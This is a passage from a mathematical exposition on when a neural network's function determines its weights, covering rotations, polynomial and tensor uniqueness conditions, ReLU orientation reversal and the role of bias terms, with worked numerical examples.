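Sine units can be mixed by rotation when a network has more than one output. A network with outputs sin(t) and cos(t) can use the hidden units sin(t) and sin(t + π/2), which equals cos(t). For any angle θ, it could instead use sin(t + θ) and sin(t + θ + π/2), with outgoing weights that rotate these back to sin(t) and cos(t). The network is irreducible, because with only one hidden unit both outputs would be multiples of the same function, apart from an added constant. It therefore has infinitely many equivalent irreducible versions. This doesn't happen with a single output, because two sine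 units with the same incoming weight then merge into one. For example, 3sin(t) + 4cos(t) is about 5sin(t + 0.93). Kůrková and Kainen's theorem doesn't cover sine, which never levels off.

### Quadratic units can be rotated

The theorem doesn't cover non-constant polynomials either, because they are unbounded. They are affinely recursive, though. For example,

(t + 1)² − 2t² + (t − 1)² = 2.

Neruda concludes that polynomials lack the uniqueness property, which requires uniqueness in networks of every size. No polynomial can satisfy this, because a polynomial of degree r in one variable has r + 1 coefficients, so any r + 2 copies of it are linearly dependent. Networks with a polynomial activation may still be unique if they have few enough units for the polynomial's degree. The networks below have no hidden or output biases.

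At degree 2, the rotation problem from linear networks returns. With σ(t) = t², two equal outgoing weights and two inputs,

x₁² + x₂² = ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)².

At (3, 1), the left side is 9 + 1 and the right side is 8 + 2, so both equal 10. Each unit on the left depends on only one input, while each unit on the right depends on both. Any other pair of perpendicular directions would also give the same function.

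To see why, we can write a quadratic network with one output as

f(x) = Σ a_i (w_i·x)² = xᵀ(Σ a_i w_i w_iᵀ)x.

The matrix w_i w_iᵀ contains the products of the entries of w_i. The function f determines the sum S = Σ a_i w_i w_iᵀ, because the entries of S are the coefficients of f (halved off the diagonal). It determines nothing else about the weights, so any other way of writing S as a sum of such terms gives an equivalent network. If every a_i is 1 and W is the matrix with rows w_i, then S = WᵀW. Replacing W with QW, for any orthogonal matrix Q, leaves S unchanged, because WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW.

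In a linear network, the new hidden values are mixtures of the old ones, but here the rotation mixes the incoming weights before the squaring. The unit ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² equals ½x₁² + x₁x₂ + ½x₂², and no weighted sum of the original units x₁² and x₂² contains the product x₁x₂. An equivalent network can therefore have a unit whose values we cannot compute from those of the original units.

If the outgoing weights have different signs, the equivalent weights can grow without limit. For example,

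x₁² − x₂² = ((5x₁ + 3x₂)/4)² − ((3x₁ + 5x₂)/4)².

Any two numbers whose squares differ by 1 can replace 5/4 and 3/4. A preference for small weights would select the original units here. It would not select one set of units for x₁² + x₂², because rotation leaves the total size of the weights unchanged.

### Cubic units can be unique

The same rotation does not preserve a sum of cubes. At (3, 1), x₁³ + x₂³ is 28, but the sum of the cubes of the rotated units is about 25.5. We can use linear independence again to rule out every alternative.

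Two competing networks with two units each have at most four different units between them. Without biases, a quadratic network with two inputs has only three coefficients, for x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Four squares must therefore be linearly dependent. A cubic network has four coefficients, for x₁³, x₁²x₂, x₁x₂² and x₂³. If no two of the four incoming weight vectors are proportional, the four cubes are linearly independent. (Their coefficients form a matrix whose determinant is zero only if two of the vectors are proportional.)

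The rest of the argument goes as it did for tanh. If two cubic units have nonzero outgoing weights and their incoming weights are not proportional, the only two-unit cubic networks that compute the same function are those obtained by reordering and rescaling the units. Rescaling means multiplying a unit's incoming weights by α and dividing its outgoing weight by α³, and it includes sign flips because α can be negative.

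The same counting argument works for m units at degree 2m − 1 or higher. With more than two inputs, we restrict x to a plane on which no two of the weight vectors become proportional.

Three cubic units with two inputs are too many. For example,

⅓(x₁ + x₂)³ − ⅓x₁³ − ⅓x₂³ and (1/9)(x₁ + 2x₂)³ − (1/9)(x₁ − x₂)³ − x₂³

both equal x₁x₂(x₁ + x₂). At (1, 2), both are 6. The networks share the unit x₂³, though with different outgoing weights, and their other units are different. Neither network has a unit to spare. The function x₁x₂(x₁ + x₂) is zero along three different lines, whereas the sum of one or two cubic units is zero along only one line, unless it is zero everywhere. So uniqueness can fail for an irreducible polynomial network even at an odd degree.

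### A second output can stop the rotation

We can also make quadratic units unique by adding an output. Suppose a network with the units x₁² and x₂² has the outputs

y₁ = x₁² + x₂² and y₂ = x₁² − x₂².

The rotated units can still compute y₁, but they can't compute y₂. Their values are 8 and 2 at (3, 1) and again at (1, 3), so any output computed from them must be the same at both points. But y₂ is 8 at (3, 1) and −8 at (1, 3).

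No other pair of quadratic units can produce these outputs either. We can recover x₁² and x₂² from y₁ and y₂ by adding or subtracting them and halving the result. Each unit in an equivalent two-unit network must therefore be a weighted sum of x₁² and x₂². But sx₁² + tx₂² is a multiple of a single square (w·x)² only if s or t is zero, so the new units are the original ones, up to order and scale.

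The additional output prevents rotation only if it provides new information. If y₂ were 2x₁² + 2x₂², it would be twice y₁, and the units would be as free to rotate as before. With sine units, by contrast, the second output created the rotation problem by keeping the two units from merging.

### Tensor decomposition and Kruskal's condition

One condition covers both cubic units and additional outputs. A cubic network with one output has the coefficients

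T_jkl = Σ a_i w_ij w_ik w_il,

where w_ij is the weight from input j to unit i. These numbers form a three-way array, also called a tensor, with one index for each factor in the cube. Each hidden unit contributes a simple array made of products of its weights. Writing a tensor as a sum of as few such arrays as possible is called a canonical polyadic decomposition. To ask whether the network is unique is to ask whether this decomposition is unique.

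A quadratic network with one output gives a two-way array, the matrix S, and matrices can be split in many ways. A quadratic network with several outputs also gives a three-way array, because its coefficients need a third index to identify the output.

In 1977, Joseph Kruskal found a condition that guarantees a unique decomposition of a three-way array. It uses what is now called the Kruskal rank of a list of vectors, which is the largest k such that every k vectors in the list are linearly independent. For example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) have a Kruskal rank of 2. The vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1) have an ordinary rank of 2, but their Kruskal rank is 1 because the first two are proportional.

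Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, apply an extension of Kruskal's condition to networks with σ(t) = t^r. Let k_in be the Kruskal rank of the m incoming weight vectors and k_out that of the m outgoing weight vectors. The network is unique up to reordering and rescaling if k_in is at least 2, k_out is at least 1 and

k_out + r·k_in ≥ 2m + r.

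With one output and no zero outgoing weights, k_out is 1. We can test the condition on the earlier examples, all with two inputs and no two incoming weight vectors proportional, so that k_in is 2:

| Units | Degree | Outputs | k_out + r·k_in | 2m + r | Condition met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 9 | No |
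| 3 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 11 | Yes |

For the quadratic network with two outputs, we also need the outgoing weight vectors not to be proportional. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it does not prove that a network has other versions. But we have already seen equivalent networks for both rows where it fails.

The condition is much easier to meet if every set of up to m incoming weight vectors is linearly independent, which requires at least m inputs. With one output, degree 3 is then enough for any number of units. Degree 2 is enough with at least two outputs if no two outgoing weight vectors are proportional.

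### How many polynomial units are too many

For generic weights, the Kruskal ranks are as large as the numbers of inputs, units and outputs allow. Usevich and colleagues conclude that almost every network with d inputs, m units and n outputs is unique up to reordering and rescaling if d and m are at least 2 and

r ≥ (2m − min(n, m)) / (min(m, d) − 1).

With 10 inputs, 20 units and one output, the right side is 39/9, so degree 5 is enough. With 20 outputs instead of one, it is 20/9, so degree 3 is enough. Usevich and colleagues say that stronger results on tensors would improve the bound. The bound's advantage is that, when it holds, standard tensor algorithms can recover the weights in polynomial time.

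But adding outputs can't make the units unique if there are too many of them. Usevich and colleagues point out that at degree 2, with d inputs, uniqueness is impossible for more than d(d + 1)/2 units. There are only d(d + 1)/2 different products x_j x_k, counting squares, so any larger set of quadratic units must be linearly dependent. With 10 inputs, the limit is 55 units.

They also show that a network is never unique if it has either of two faults: a unit with no outgoing weight, or two units with proportional incoming weights. At degree 2m − 1 or higher, these are the only possible faults, because a k_in of 2 and a k_out of 1 are then enough to satisfy the condition. At lower degrees, generic networks may be unique while particular ones are not, even though no single unit looks redundant.

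Rotations can also reappear when we stack layers. Usevich and colleagues give an example with quadratic units in two hidden layers and the outputs

(x₁² + x₂²)² and (x₁² − x₂²)².

In one version of the network, the first hidden layer computes x₁² and x₂², and the next layer squares x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂². In another version, the first hidden layer computes (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², and the next layer squares x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂. With suitable output weights, both versions compute the same function, because (x₁² − x₂²)² = (x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)². The whole network is therefore not unique, even though each pair of neighboring layers is unique on its own. Usevich and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, generic deep networks have finitely many versions apart from reordering and rescaling, and they conjecture that there is only one.

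### Polynomials with several terms

A single power such as t² provides only one kind of information about the weights. A function with many terms provides more. Suppose σ(t) = s₁t + s₂t² + s₃t³ + …, with no coefficient equal to zero. For a network with one input and no biases, f(x) = Σ a_i σ(w_i x), the coefficient of x^k is s_k Σ a_i w_i^k. We know s_k, so we can divide by it to find

M_k = Σ a_i w_i^k.

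From these sums we can recover the weights. For large z, the series Σ M_k/z^k adds up to

Σ a_i w_i/(z − w_i),

which is a rational function of z. Its poles are the incoming weights, and the residue at each pole is the incoming weight times the outgoing weight. Helmke and Williamson (1992), in *Rational Parametrizations of Neural Networks*, connected one-input networks to rational functions and used the connection to solve the uniqueness problem for almost arbitrary analytic activation functions.

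If σ is a polynomial, we only know finitely many of the sums M_k, but that may be enough. Take two networks with m units each, in which every unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights and no two units in the same network have the same incoming weights. They have at most 2m different units between them. Along a suitable line, these units become σ(c₁t), σ(c₂t) and so on, where the c_i are nonzero and all different. If a weighted sum of these with coefficients λ_i is zero, then

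Σ λ_i c_i^k = 0 for k = 1, …, 2m,

as long as the first 2m coefficients of σ are nonzero. The only solution is for every λ_i to be zero, so the units are linearly independent. The networks are therefore the same up to reordering. They can't be rescaled either, because σ has terms of different degrees. For two units, (t + 1)⁴ − 1 = 4t + 6t² + 4t³ + t⁴ is enough.

In *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues reached the same conclusion for shallow networks as part of a more general result. They call a unit inactive if all its incoming or all its outgoing weights are zero, and redundant if its incoming weights are nonzero but equal another unit's. For a generic polynomial σ of high enough degree with σ(0) = 0, the function of a shallow network without biases determines its weights up to reordering of the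 hidden units if and only if the network has no inactive or redundant units. This result may fail for particular choices of σ, but for every other such σ it covers all networks without inactive or redundant units, whereas the theorem of Usevich and colleagues for generic weights may fail for particular choices of weights.

Kohn and colleagues give 7m² as a sufficient degree, although their general formula gives 8m² for a shallow network. For two units, 7m² is 28, but degree 4 is enough by the argument above. Their bound is much larger because their method is designed for deeper networks, where each unit applies σ to a polynomial instead of a weighted sum of inputs. They start from Donald Newman and Morton Slater's 1979 theorem that the r-th powers of k nonzero polynomials are linearly independent if no two of the polynomials are proportional and r is greater than k(k − 2). For k = 3, this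 is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem for polynomials.

Kohn and colleagues conjecture that a generic polynomial σ of high enough degree does the same for any k distinct, non-constant polynomials. They have proved this for two polynomials, and for any number of polynomials if the required degree of σ may depend on the degrees of those polynomials. This settles the question for shallow networks and for deep networks whose activation functions increase in degree fast enough from layer to layer. The question is still open for deep networks that use the same generic polynomial in every layer, but they give specific activation functions that work at any depth, such as (t + 1)^r − 1 with r at least 4D² − 1, where D is the number of units in the widest hidden layer.

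Exact uniqueness can depend on very small terms in the activation function. For example, if σ(t) = t² + 0.001(t + t³ + t⁴), the coefficients of t through t⁴ are all nonzero, so the two-unit network σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) is unique up to reordering. The network outputs about 10.114 at the input (3, 1), and rotating its incoming weights by 45° changes this only slightly, to about 10.098.

The construction that Vlačić and Bölcskei used to approximate tanh also gives activation functions that are arbitrarily close to the clipped ReLU but whose distinct copies are linearly independent. If such a function differs from the clipped ReLU by less than ε everywhere, a unit that uses it no longer computes exactly the same function as its two halves combined, but the two outputs differ by less than 2ε on every input.

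## ReLU networks: unique boundaries, sometimes reversible units

Kůrková and Kainen's theorem doesn't cover the ReLU, which never levels off for large inputs. But a ReLU network's function bends along each hidden unit's boundary, the hyperplane w·x + b = 0 between the inputs where the unit is zero and those where it is active (positive). For almost all weights, these bends and the slopes between them determine every unit up to order and scale. In exceptional networks, we can reverse some units, making them active on the other side of their boundaries, without changing the function.

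### Rescaling a unit

As we saw earlier, a ReLU network's function stays the same if we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α and divide its outgoing weight by α. For example,

6ReLU(x − 2) = 2ReLU(3x − 6) = ReLU(6x − 12).

In all three versions, the unit is active when x is above 2. At x = 3 its value is 1, 3 or 6, so that value means little without the outgoing weight. The factor α has to be positive because ReLU(−z) does not equal −ReLU(z), so the sign flip that works for tanh does not work here.

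Fixing each unit's scale by convention removes the freedom to rescale. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) scales each unit so that its outgoing weight is 1 or −1. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give each incoming weight vector a length of 1.

Each unit can be rescaled independently, so a network with m units has m fewer effective parameters than its total count. With 10 inputs and 20 units, that leaves 221 out of 241. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) limit the size of the parameters and inputs, then estimate how many functions are needed to have one within ε of every network. Counting parameters alone gives an upper bound that grows like ε^(−241) as ε shrinks. Accounting for rescaling improves the exponent to −221, and accounting for reordering divides the bound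 by 20!. Their lower bound for one hidden layer has the same exponent, −221, so most of these networks cannot have any further continuous symmetry.

### Finding a unit from the bends

On one side of its boundary, unit i adds nothing to the output. On the other side it adds a_i(w_i·x + b_i), which has gradient a_i w_i. The gradient of the whole function therefore jumps by a_i w_i when we cross from the inactive side to the active side. For example, the network

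f(x) = 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

has two boundaries, which divide the plane into four regions:

| Region | Active units | Gradient of f |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 1, x₁ + x₂ < 0 | None | (0, 0) |
| x₁ > 1, x₁ + x₂ < 0 | First | (2, 0) |
| x₁ < 1, x₁ + x₂ > 0 | Second | (−1, −1) |
| x₁ > 1, x₁ + x₂ > 0 | Both | (1, −1) |

Crossing the line x₁ = 1 from left to right always adds (2, 0), whether or not the second unit is active.

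Now suppose we know only the function. The gradient's jump of (2, 0) at x₁ = 1 could come from 2ReLU(x₁ − 1), which adds a gradient of (2, 0) by switching on as we cross to the right, or from 2ReLU(1 − x₁), which removes a gradient of (−2, 0) by switching off. In general, the jump gives the unit's boundary, the size of a_i w_i and the sign of a_i, which is positive if the function bends upwards. It does not give the unit's orientation, meaning the side of the boundary on which the unit is active.

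To find the orientations, we have to look at the function as a whole. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, use a standard fact from geometry: the jumps determine a piecewise linear function up to adding a linear function and a constant. This is because the difference between two functions with the same jumps has no bends. Each choice of orientations in the example therefore gives f except for a missing term of this kind:

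| Units reversed | Term needed to recover f |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| First | 2x₁ − 2 |
| Second | −x₁ − x₂ |
| Both | x₁ − x₂ − 2 |

The output bias can add a constant but not a term that varies with x. The units must therefore keep their original orientations, so any two-unit ReLU network that computes f is the original network, up to reordering and rescaling of its units.

These bends lie at real inputs, unlike the poles that identified tanh units, which lay at complex ones. Someone who can query a ReLU network can therefore look for the bends by moving the input along a line and checking where the output's slope changes. Deng and colleagues cite several studies that use such bends to reconstruct a network's weights from its outputs.

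### When orientation is free

For any z,

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

If z is positive, the left side is z − 0, and if z is negative, it is 0 − (−z). Reversing a unit, by negating its incoming weights and bias but keeping its outgoing weight, therefore changes the network's output by a linear function and a constant. If we reverse every unit in a set F, we have to add

Σ_F a_i(w_i·x + b_i)

to restore the original output. The output bias can supply this whenever Σ_F a_i w_i = 0, because only the constant Σ_F a_i b_i is left. The simplest example has two units with one input:

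ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) = ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1) − 2.

The products a_i w_i are 1 and −1, which add up to zero, and the biases add up to −2. The two networks can be compared on four inputs:

| x | Hidden values, original | Hidden values, reversed | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | (0, 2) | (4, 0) | 2 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 |
| 3 | (2, 0) | (0, 4) | 2 |

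The first unit in the original network is active when x is above 1, while its counterpart in the reversed network is active when x is below 1. Someone interpreting the original network might describe its units as detectors for large positive and large negative inputs. But in the reversed network, both units are active at x = 0, where both original units are zero. The function is flat between −1 and 1 in either case, so its shape there doesn't show whether the units are inactive or active with slopes that cancel.

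This ambiguity is more serious than the tanh sign flip, where we can compute either version of a unit from the other. Both original ReLU units are zero at x = 0 and at x = 0.5, so we cannot use the original hidden values to distinguish these inputs, but we can use the reversed ones. The two networks compute the same function, but their hidden layers contain different information about the input.

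With more inputs, the exception can be harder to spot. Ramakrishnan gives the networks

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6 and

ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

The incoming weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) add up to zero, so we can reverse all three units together. The units' boundaries form a triangle, inside which both networks output −6, although no unit is active in the first network and all three are active in the second. The boundaries are in general position, and the first network meets the geometric conditions of a lemma in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023). According to that lemma, reordering and rescaling the units should be the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. Ramakrishnan presents the pair of networks as a counterexample.

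A single unit with nonzero weights can never be reversed on its own, because a_i w_i would have to be zero. Two units need opposite values of a_i w_i, which makes their boundaries parallel. If all the incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, no set of units satisfies the condition. Random weights satisfy it with probability zero, but some natural designs satisfy it exactly. For instance, one can build a network that ignores the sign of its input from mirrored pairs such as

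aReLU(w·x + b) + aReLU(−w·x + b).

Every such pair is reversible.

Further outputs can fix the orientation, as they did for quadratic units. If we add a second output, ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), to the worked example, its products a_i w_i add up to 2 instead of 0. Reversing the units would still preserve the first output, but the second would need an extra term of 2x, which no output bias can supply. In general, reversing the units in F requires the products to cancel for every output separately, which is impossible if the outgoing weight vectors of those units are linearly independent.

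### Softplus, GELU and SiLU

As noted earlier, three smooth relatives of the ReLU satisfy the same identity. We can check each one:

- Softplus is log(1 + e^z). Subtracting its value at −z gives log((1 + e^z)/(1 + e^(−z))), which is log(e^z) = z.
- SiLU is z·s(z), where s is the sigmoid. Subtracting its value at −z gives z(s(z) + s(−z)), and s(z) + s(−z) = 1.
- GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Since Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1, the calculation is the same as for SiLU.

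We can therefore reverse a set of these units under the same condition, Σ_F a_i w_i = 0. If we replace every ReLU in the worked example with softplus, both networks output about 0.627 at x = 0. But the smooth functions don't allow rescaling. For example, softplus(2z) does not equal 2softplus(z).

Reversal is possible for any activation function σ whose odd part is a multiple of z, because σ(z) − σ(−z) is twice the odd part. This includes the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope, such as 0.01, for negative z instead of being flat. With that slope the difference is 1.01z, so the output bias has to change by 1.01 times as much as it does for the ReLU.

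For softplus, we can use the tanh proof to show that there are no other symmetries between networks that meet the three conditions from Sussmann's theorem. The derivative of softplus is the sigmoid. If we differentiate the network's function in a fixed direction v, we get

Σ a_i(w_i·v)s(w_i·x + b_i).

Sigmoids are linearly independent in the same way as tanh units, so the units of two equivalent networks must match, with equal or opposite incoming weights and biases. Since s(−z) = 1 − s(z), opposite units must have the same outgoing weight, and each such pair leaves a constant a_i(w_i·v). These constants must sum to zero for every v, which is the condition for reversal. The identity shows that GELU and SiLU units can also be reversible, but it does not rule out other symmetries for them.

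### The full classification

The bends in ReLU networks allow a different proof. As before, we subtract one network from another that computes the same function. This gives a network that outputs zero everywhere, and we remove its redundant units. This time we can merge any units that share a boundary and an orientation, even if their incoming weights differ in size. For example, 2ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(3x − 3) = 5ReLU(x − 1).

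Each remaining boundary now belongs either to one unit or to two units with opposite orientations. A single unit would bend the output at its boundary, and units with other boundaries could not cancel this bend along the whole boundary. So every unit must belong to a pair. After rescaling, the jumps in a pair cancel only if it has the form

a(ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)) = az.

The linear functions az from all the pairs must therefore add up to a constant, which the output biases cancel.

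Ramakrishnan proves this classification by restricting the network to a line and checking where it is differentiable. The classification gives a test for whether two networks compute the same function. We subtract one network from the other, simplify, and check that any remaining units form pairs that cancel in this way. If the networks have several outputs, we repeat the test for each output.

Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu had already given a complete characterization of these networks in *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (2020), which counts the output layer as the second layer. They concluded that only degenerate networks allow transformations other than the two well-known ones. They also noted that simplifying a network removes only some of the degenerate cases. The worked example shows why, since its two versions differ even though neither has an unnecessary unit.

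Ramakrishnan gives explicit conditions under which only reordering and rescaling remain for a network with one output:

- Every outgoing weight is nonzero.
- No two units share a boundary, meaning that no (w_i, b_i) is a multiple of another.
- No sum of some of the products a_i w_i, with a plus or minus sign in front of each, is zero.

These conditions exclude only the solutions of finitely many polynomial equations, so they hold for generic weights. The last condition is stricter than necessary. The network ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x + 1) fails it because 1 − 1 = 0, but the network is still unique up to reordering and rescaling. Reversal depends on sums without minus signs, which here are 1, 1 and 2, none of which is zero.

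Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen studied which parameter transformations preserve the function of every tanh network. For ReLU networks, Deng and colleagues prove that reordering and rescaling generate all such transformations that are quasianalytic, a smoothness condition slightly weaker than being analytic. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks whose hidden layers all have at least two units or channels. Orientation reversal does not contradict the theorem, because it preserves the function only at special parameter settings.

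### Units that share a boundary

If two units share a boundary but have opposite orientations, we can't always merge them. We can write their combined contribution as

pReLU(z) + qReLU(−z) = (p + q)ReLU(z) − qz.

The bend at the boundary determines only the sum p + q. To find p and q separately, we also need to know how much of the network's linear part comes from this pair, and we cannot always determine this.

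In the extreme case, p + q = 0 and the boundary disappears altogether. For any number b,

ReLU(x + b) − ReLU(−x − b) − b = x.

The two units separate positive inputs from negative ones when b = 0, and inputs above −5 from inputs below it when b = 5. A single ReLU unit can't compute f(x) = x on all inputs, because its output is constant on one side of its boundary, so each of these two-unit networks is irreducible. Yet they form a continuous family whose boundaries can be anywhere on the line. Irreducibility therefore doesn't determine even the boundaries of a ReLU network, although it determines the units of a tanh network up to order and sign.

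Opposite units can also hide redundancy. In the network

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(−x − 1),

no two units have the same boundary and orientation, so none of them can be merged directly. But the function is |x − 1| + |x + 1|, which two units can compute as 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(−x − 1) + 2. At x = 3, for example, both networks output 6. The linear functions from the two pairs have parallel gradients, so we can shift weight between the pairs until two of the units are no longer needed.

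### Units that never switch off

The classification assumes that every input is possible. If the network receives only some inputs, the boundaries of some units may lie outside the data. A unit that is zero on all the data contributes nothing, so its weights can take any values that keep it zero. Units that are active on all the data behave like linear units, as we saw with nonnegative inputs, so the rotation problem returns when there are several of them.

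Suppose both inputs are nonnegative, and a network has the hidden units ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) and the outputs

y₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ + 3x₂.

We can replace the units with the mixtures h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), which are also always on. The same outputs are then

y₁ = (5h₁ − h₂)/3 and y₂ = (5h₂ − h₁)/3.

At the input (1, 2), the original hidden values are 1 and 2, and the new ones are 4 and 5. Both networks output (5, 7).

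Not every mixture works on all nonnegative inputs. The earlier 45° rotation used x₁ − x₂, which is negative at (0, 1), so a ReLU would change it. But if the inputs are also at most 1, a hidden bias can keep this unit on. We can use h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with

y₁ = h₁ + 2h₂ − 1 and y₂ = −h₁ + 2h₂ + 1.

At (0, 1), the hidden values are 0 and 1, and the outputs are 1 and 3, which is correct. On any bounded set of inputs, any invertible mixture of always-on units can replace those units if the biases are large enough to keep the new units on.

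Always-on units can also make other units reversible. On nonnegative inputs,

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂).

At (2, 1), both sides are 6. Reversing the first unit removes x₁ − x₂ from the sum, and changing the always-on unit's weights restores it. This isn't possible for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁), because the always-on part would have to become 2x₁ − x₂, and the coefficients of a single always-on unit's contribution must have the same sign.

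Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe all the equivalent networks when the inputs are nonnegative, for generic networks with no units to spare. Suppose the network has d inputs, n outputs and k always-on units. Each other unit has its own visible boundary, which stays fixed, and the freedom that remains depends on k:

| Always-on units | Orientation of the other units | Dimension of the continuous family |
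|---|---|---|
| k less than both d and n | Fixed | k² |
| k = d, with d ≤ n | Free | k² |
| k = n, with n < d | Free if the always-on units can supply the missing linear part | k² |
| k = n + 1, with n + 1 ≤ d | Free | n² + n + d |

These dimensions exclude rescaling. In the first three rows, k² − k dimensions come from mixing the always-on units, and the other k come from changing their hidden biases, which the output biases can offset. With no always-on units, the first row gives dimension zero, so the network is unique up to reordering and rescaling. If there is a single always-on unit and at least two inputs and two outputs, the function determines that unit's direction but not its threshold. When there are as many always-on units as inputs and at least as many outputs, the always-on units can supply any linear function, so we can reverse each of the remaining units independently.

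### Deeper ReLU networks

In a deeper network, each later hidden layer receives nonnegative inputs, so its units can easily be always on. But Grillo and Montúfar prove that if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is an open set of parameters that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. They also construct open sets where this fails even though no smaller version of the network can compute the function, so non-uniqueness is not limited to rare parameter choices. Which case is more common depends on the architecture. Gegenfurtner and colleagues study networks with two hidden layers, where the first has at least two units and no more units than there are inputs. With ten units in each hidden layer, at least 99% of the parameter space (by volume within a ball) is identifiable, but with two units in the first layer and ten in the second, at most about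 26% is. Experiments by Grigsby and colleagues indicate that, at the start of training, extra symmetries become more likely with depth and less likely with greater width and more inputs. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) describes some symmetries that span three or more layers, so changing one layer at a time does not account for all of them.

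## What bias terms change

Sussmann's theorem covers networks with hidden biases and an output bias, whereas most of the polynomial networks we looked at had neither. We can treat a bias as an ordinary weight by adding an input x₀ that always equals 1. Then w·x + b equals w·x + bx₀, so the bias becomes the weight on the new input. In *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, Shalizi removes the biases from his description of a network this way, adding a unit whose value is always 1.

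Usevich and colleagues apply the same device to networks with σ(t) = t^r. If W and V contain the incoming and outgoing weights, and b and c the hidden and output biases, they replace W and V with

[W b; 0 1] and [V c].

The bottom row of the first matrix copies x₀ into an extra hidden unit. This unit outputs 1^r = 1, and its outgoing weight is the output bias. A network with d inputs, m hidden units and biases therefore becomes one with d + 1 inputs, m + 1 hidden units and no biases.

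A uniqueness theorem for networks with d + 1 inputs assumes that we know the output for every value of the bias input x₀, but we know it only for x₀ = 1. This is enough when the activation function is a power, because multiplying all the inputs by k, including x₀, multiplies the output by k^r. For example, the output at (x, x₀) = (6, 2) is 2^r times the output at (3, 1). For other activation functions, knowing the output only at x₀ = 1 can leave a parameter completely undetermined.

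### Exponential units

If σ(t) = e^t, then

ae^(w·x + b) = (ae^b)e^(w·x).

For a hidden unit that contributes ae^(wx + b), the function determines w and the product ae^b, but not a or b separately. For example, 2e^(x + 1), 5.44e^x and e^(x + 1.69) are the same function, apart from rounding. We could tell them apart if we could vary the bias input x₀, which is fixed at 1. At x = 0, all three output about 5.44 when x₀ = 1, but they would output 2, 5.44 and 1 if x₀ were 0.

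Shifting an exponential curve sideways has the same effect as rescaling it vertically, so the bias of an exponential unit doesn't mark a threshold. One exponential unit can replace two that have the same incoming weights, even if their biases differ. For instance, 2e^(x + 1) + 3e^(x − 1) is about 6.54e^x.

Without hidden biases, the function of a network of exponential units determines its weights up to the order of the units, provided no unit is redundant. This is because exponentials e^(w·x) with different nonzero w are linearly independent, even together with a constant. With biases, the function still determines each unit's incoming weights, but not its bias or outgoing weight, because rescaling the outgoing weight can offset a change in the bias.

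### What hidden biases add to a tanh network

The network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) computes a bump. Its output is about 1.52 at x = 0 and falls to about 0.04 at x = ±3. If we remove the hidden biases, both units become tanh(x) and the network outputs 0 for every x.

A tanh network with no biases can only compute odd functions, because negating the input negates every unit. It therefore can't compute a bump or any other function that has the same nonzero value at x = 1 and x = −1. *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases* (Fornasier, Klock and colleagues, 2022) notes that such a network always outputs zero when the input is zero, and that most of the known theorems about shallow networks approximating arbitrary functions would fail without biases.

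Adding only an output bias c changes f(−x) = −f(x) to f(−x) = −f(x) + 2c, so the graph still has a half-turn symmetry, now about the point (0, c). *Breaking Symmetries of the Reservoir Equations in Echo State Networks* (2020) derives the same equation for recurrent networks that predict time series. The researchers gave one such network, which had an output bias, a sign-reversed copy of its data. Its predictions were somewhat perturbed but still followed a mirror image of the original system. The output bias adds only one number per output, so it can do little to represent the difference between an input and its negative.

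Biases let a network compute more functions, but they can make its units harder to determine. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag prove a uniqueness result for networks without biases. Their paper is about recurrent networks, but when such a network starts from zero, its first output is that of a shallow network. They assume that the activation function σ is odd and infinitely differentiable, with a nonzero slope and infinitely many nonzero derivatives at zero. If every unit has nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two incoming weight vectors are equal or opposite, the network is unique up to reordering and sign flips of its units.

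The core of the proof is short. Suppose

Σ c_i σ(ρ_i t) = 0 for every t,

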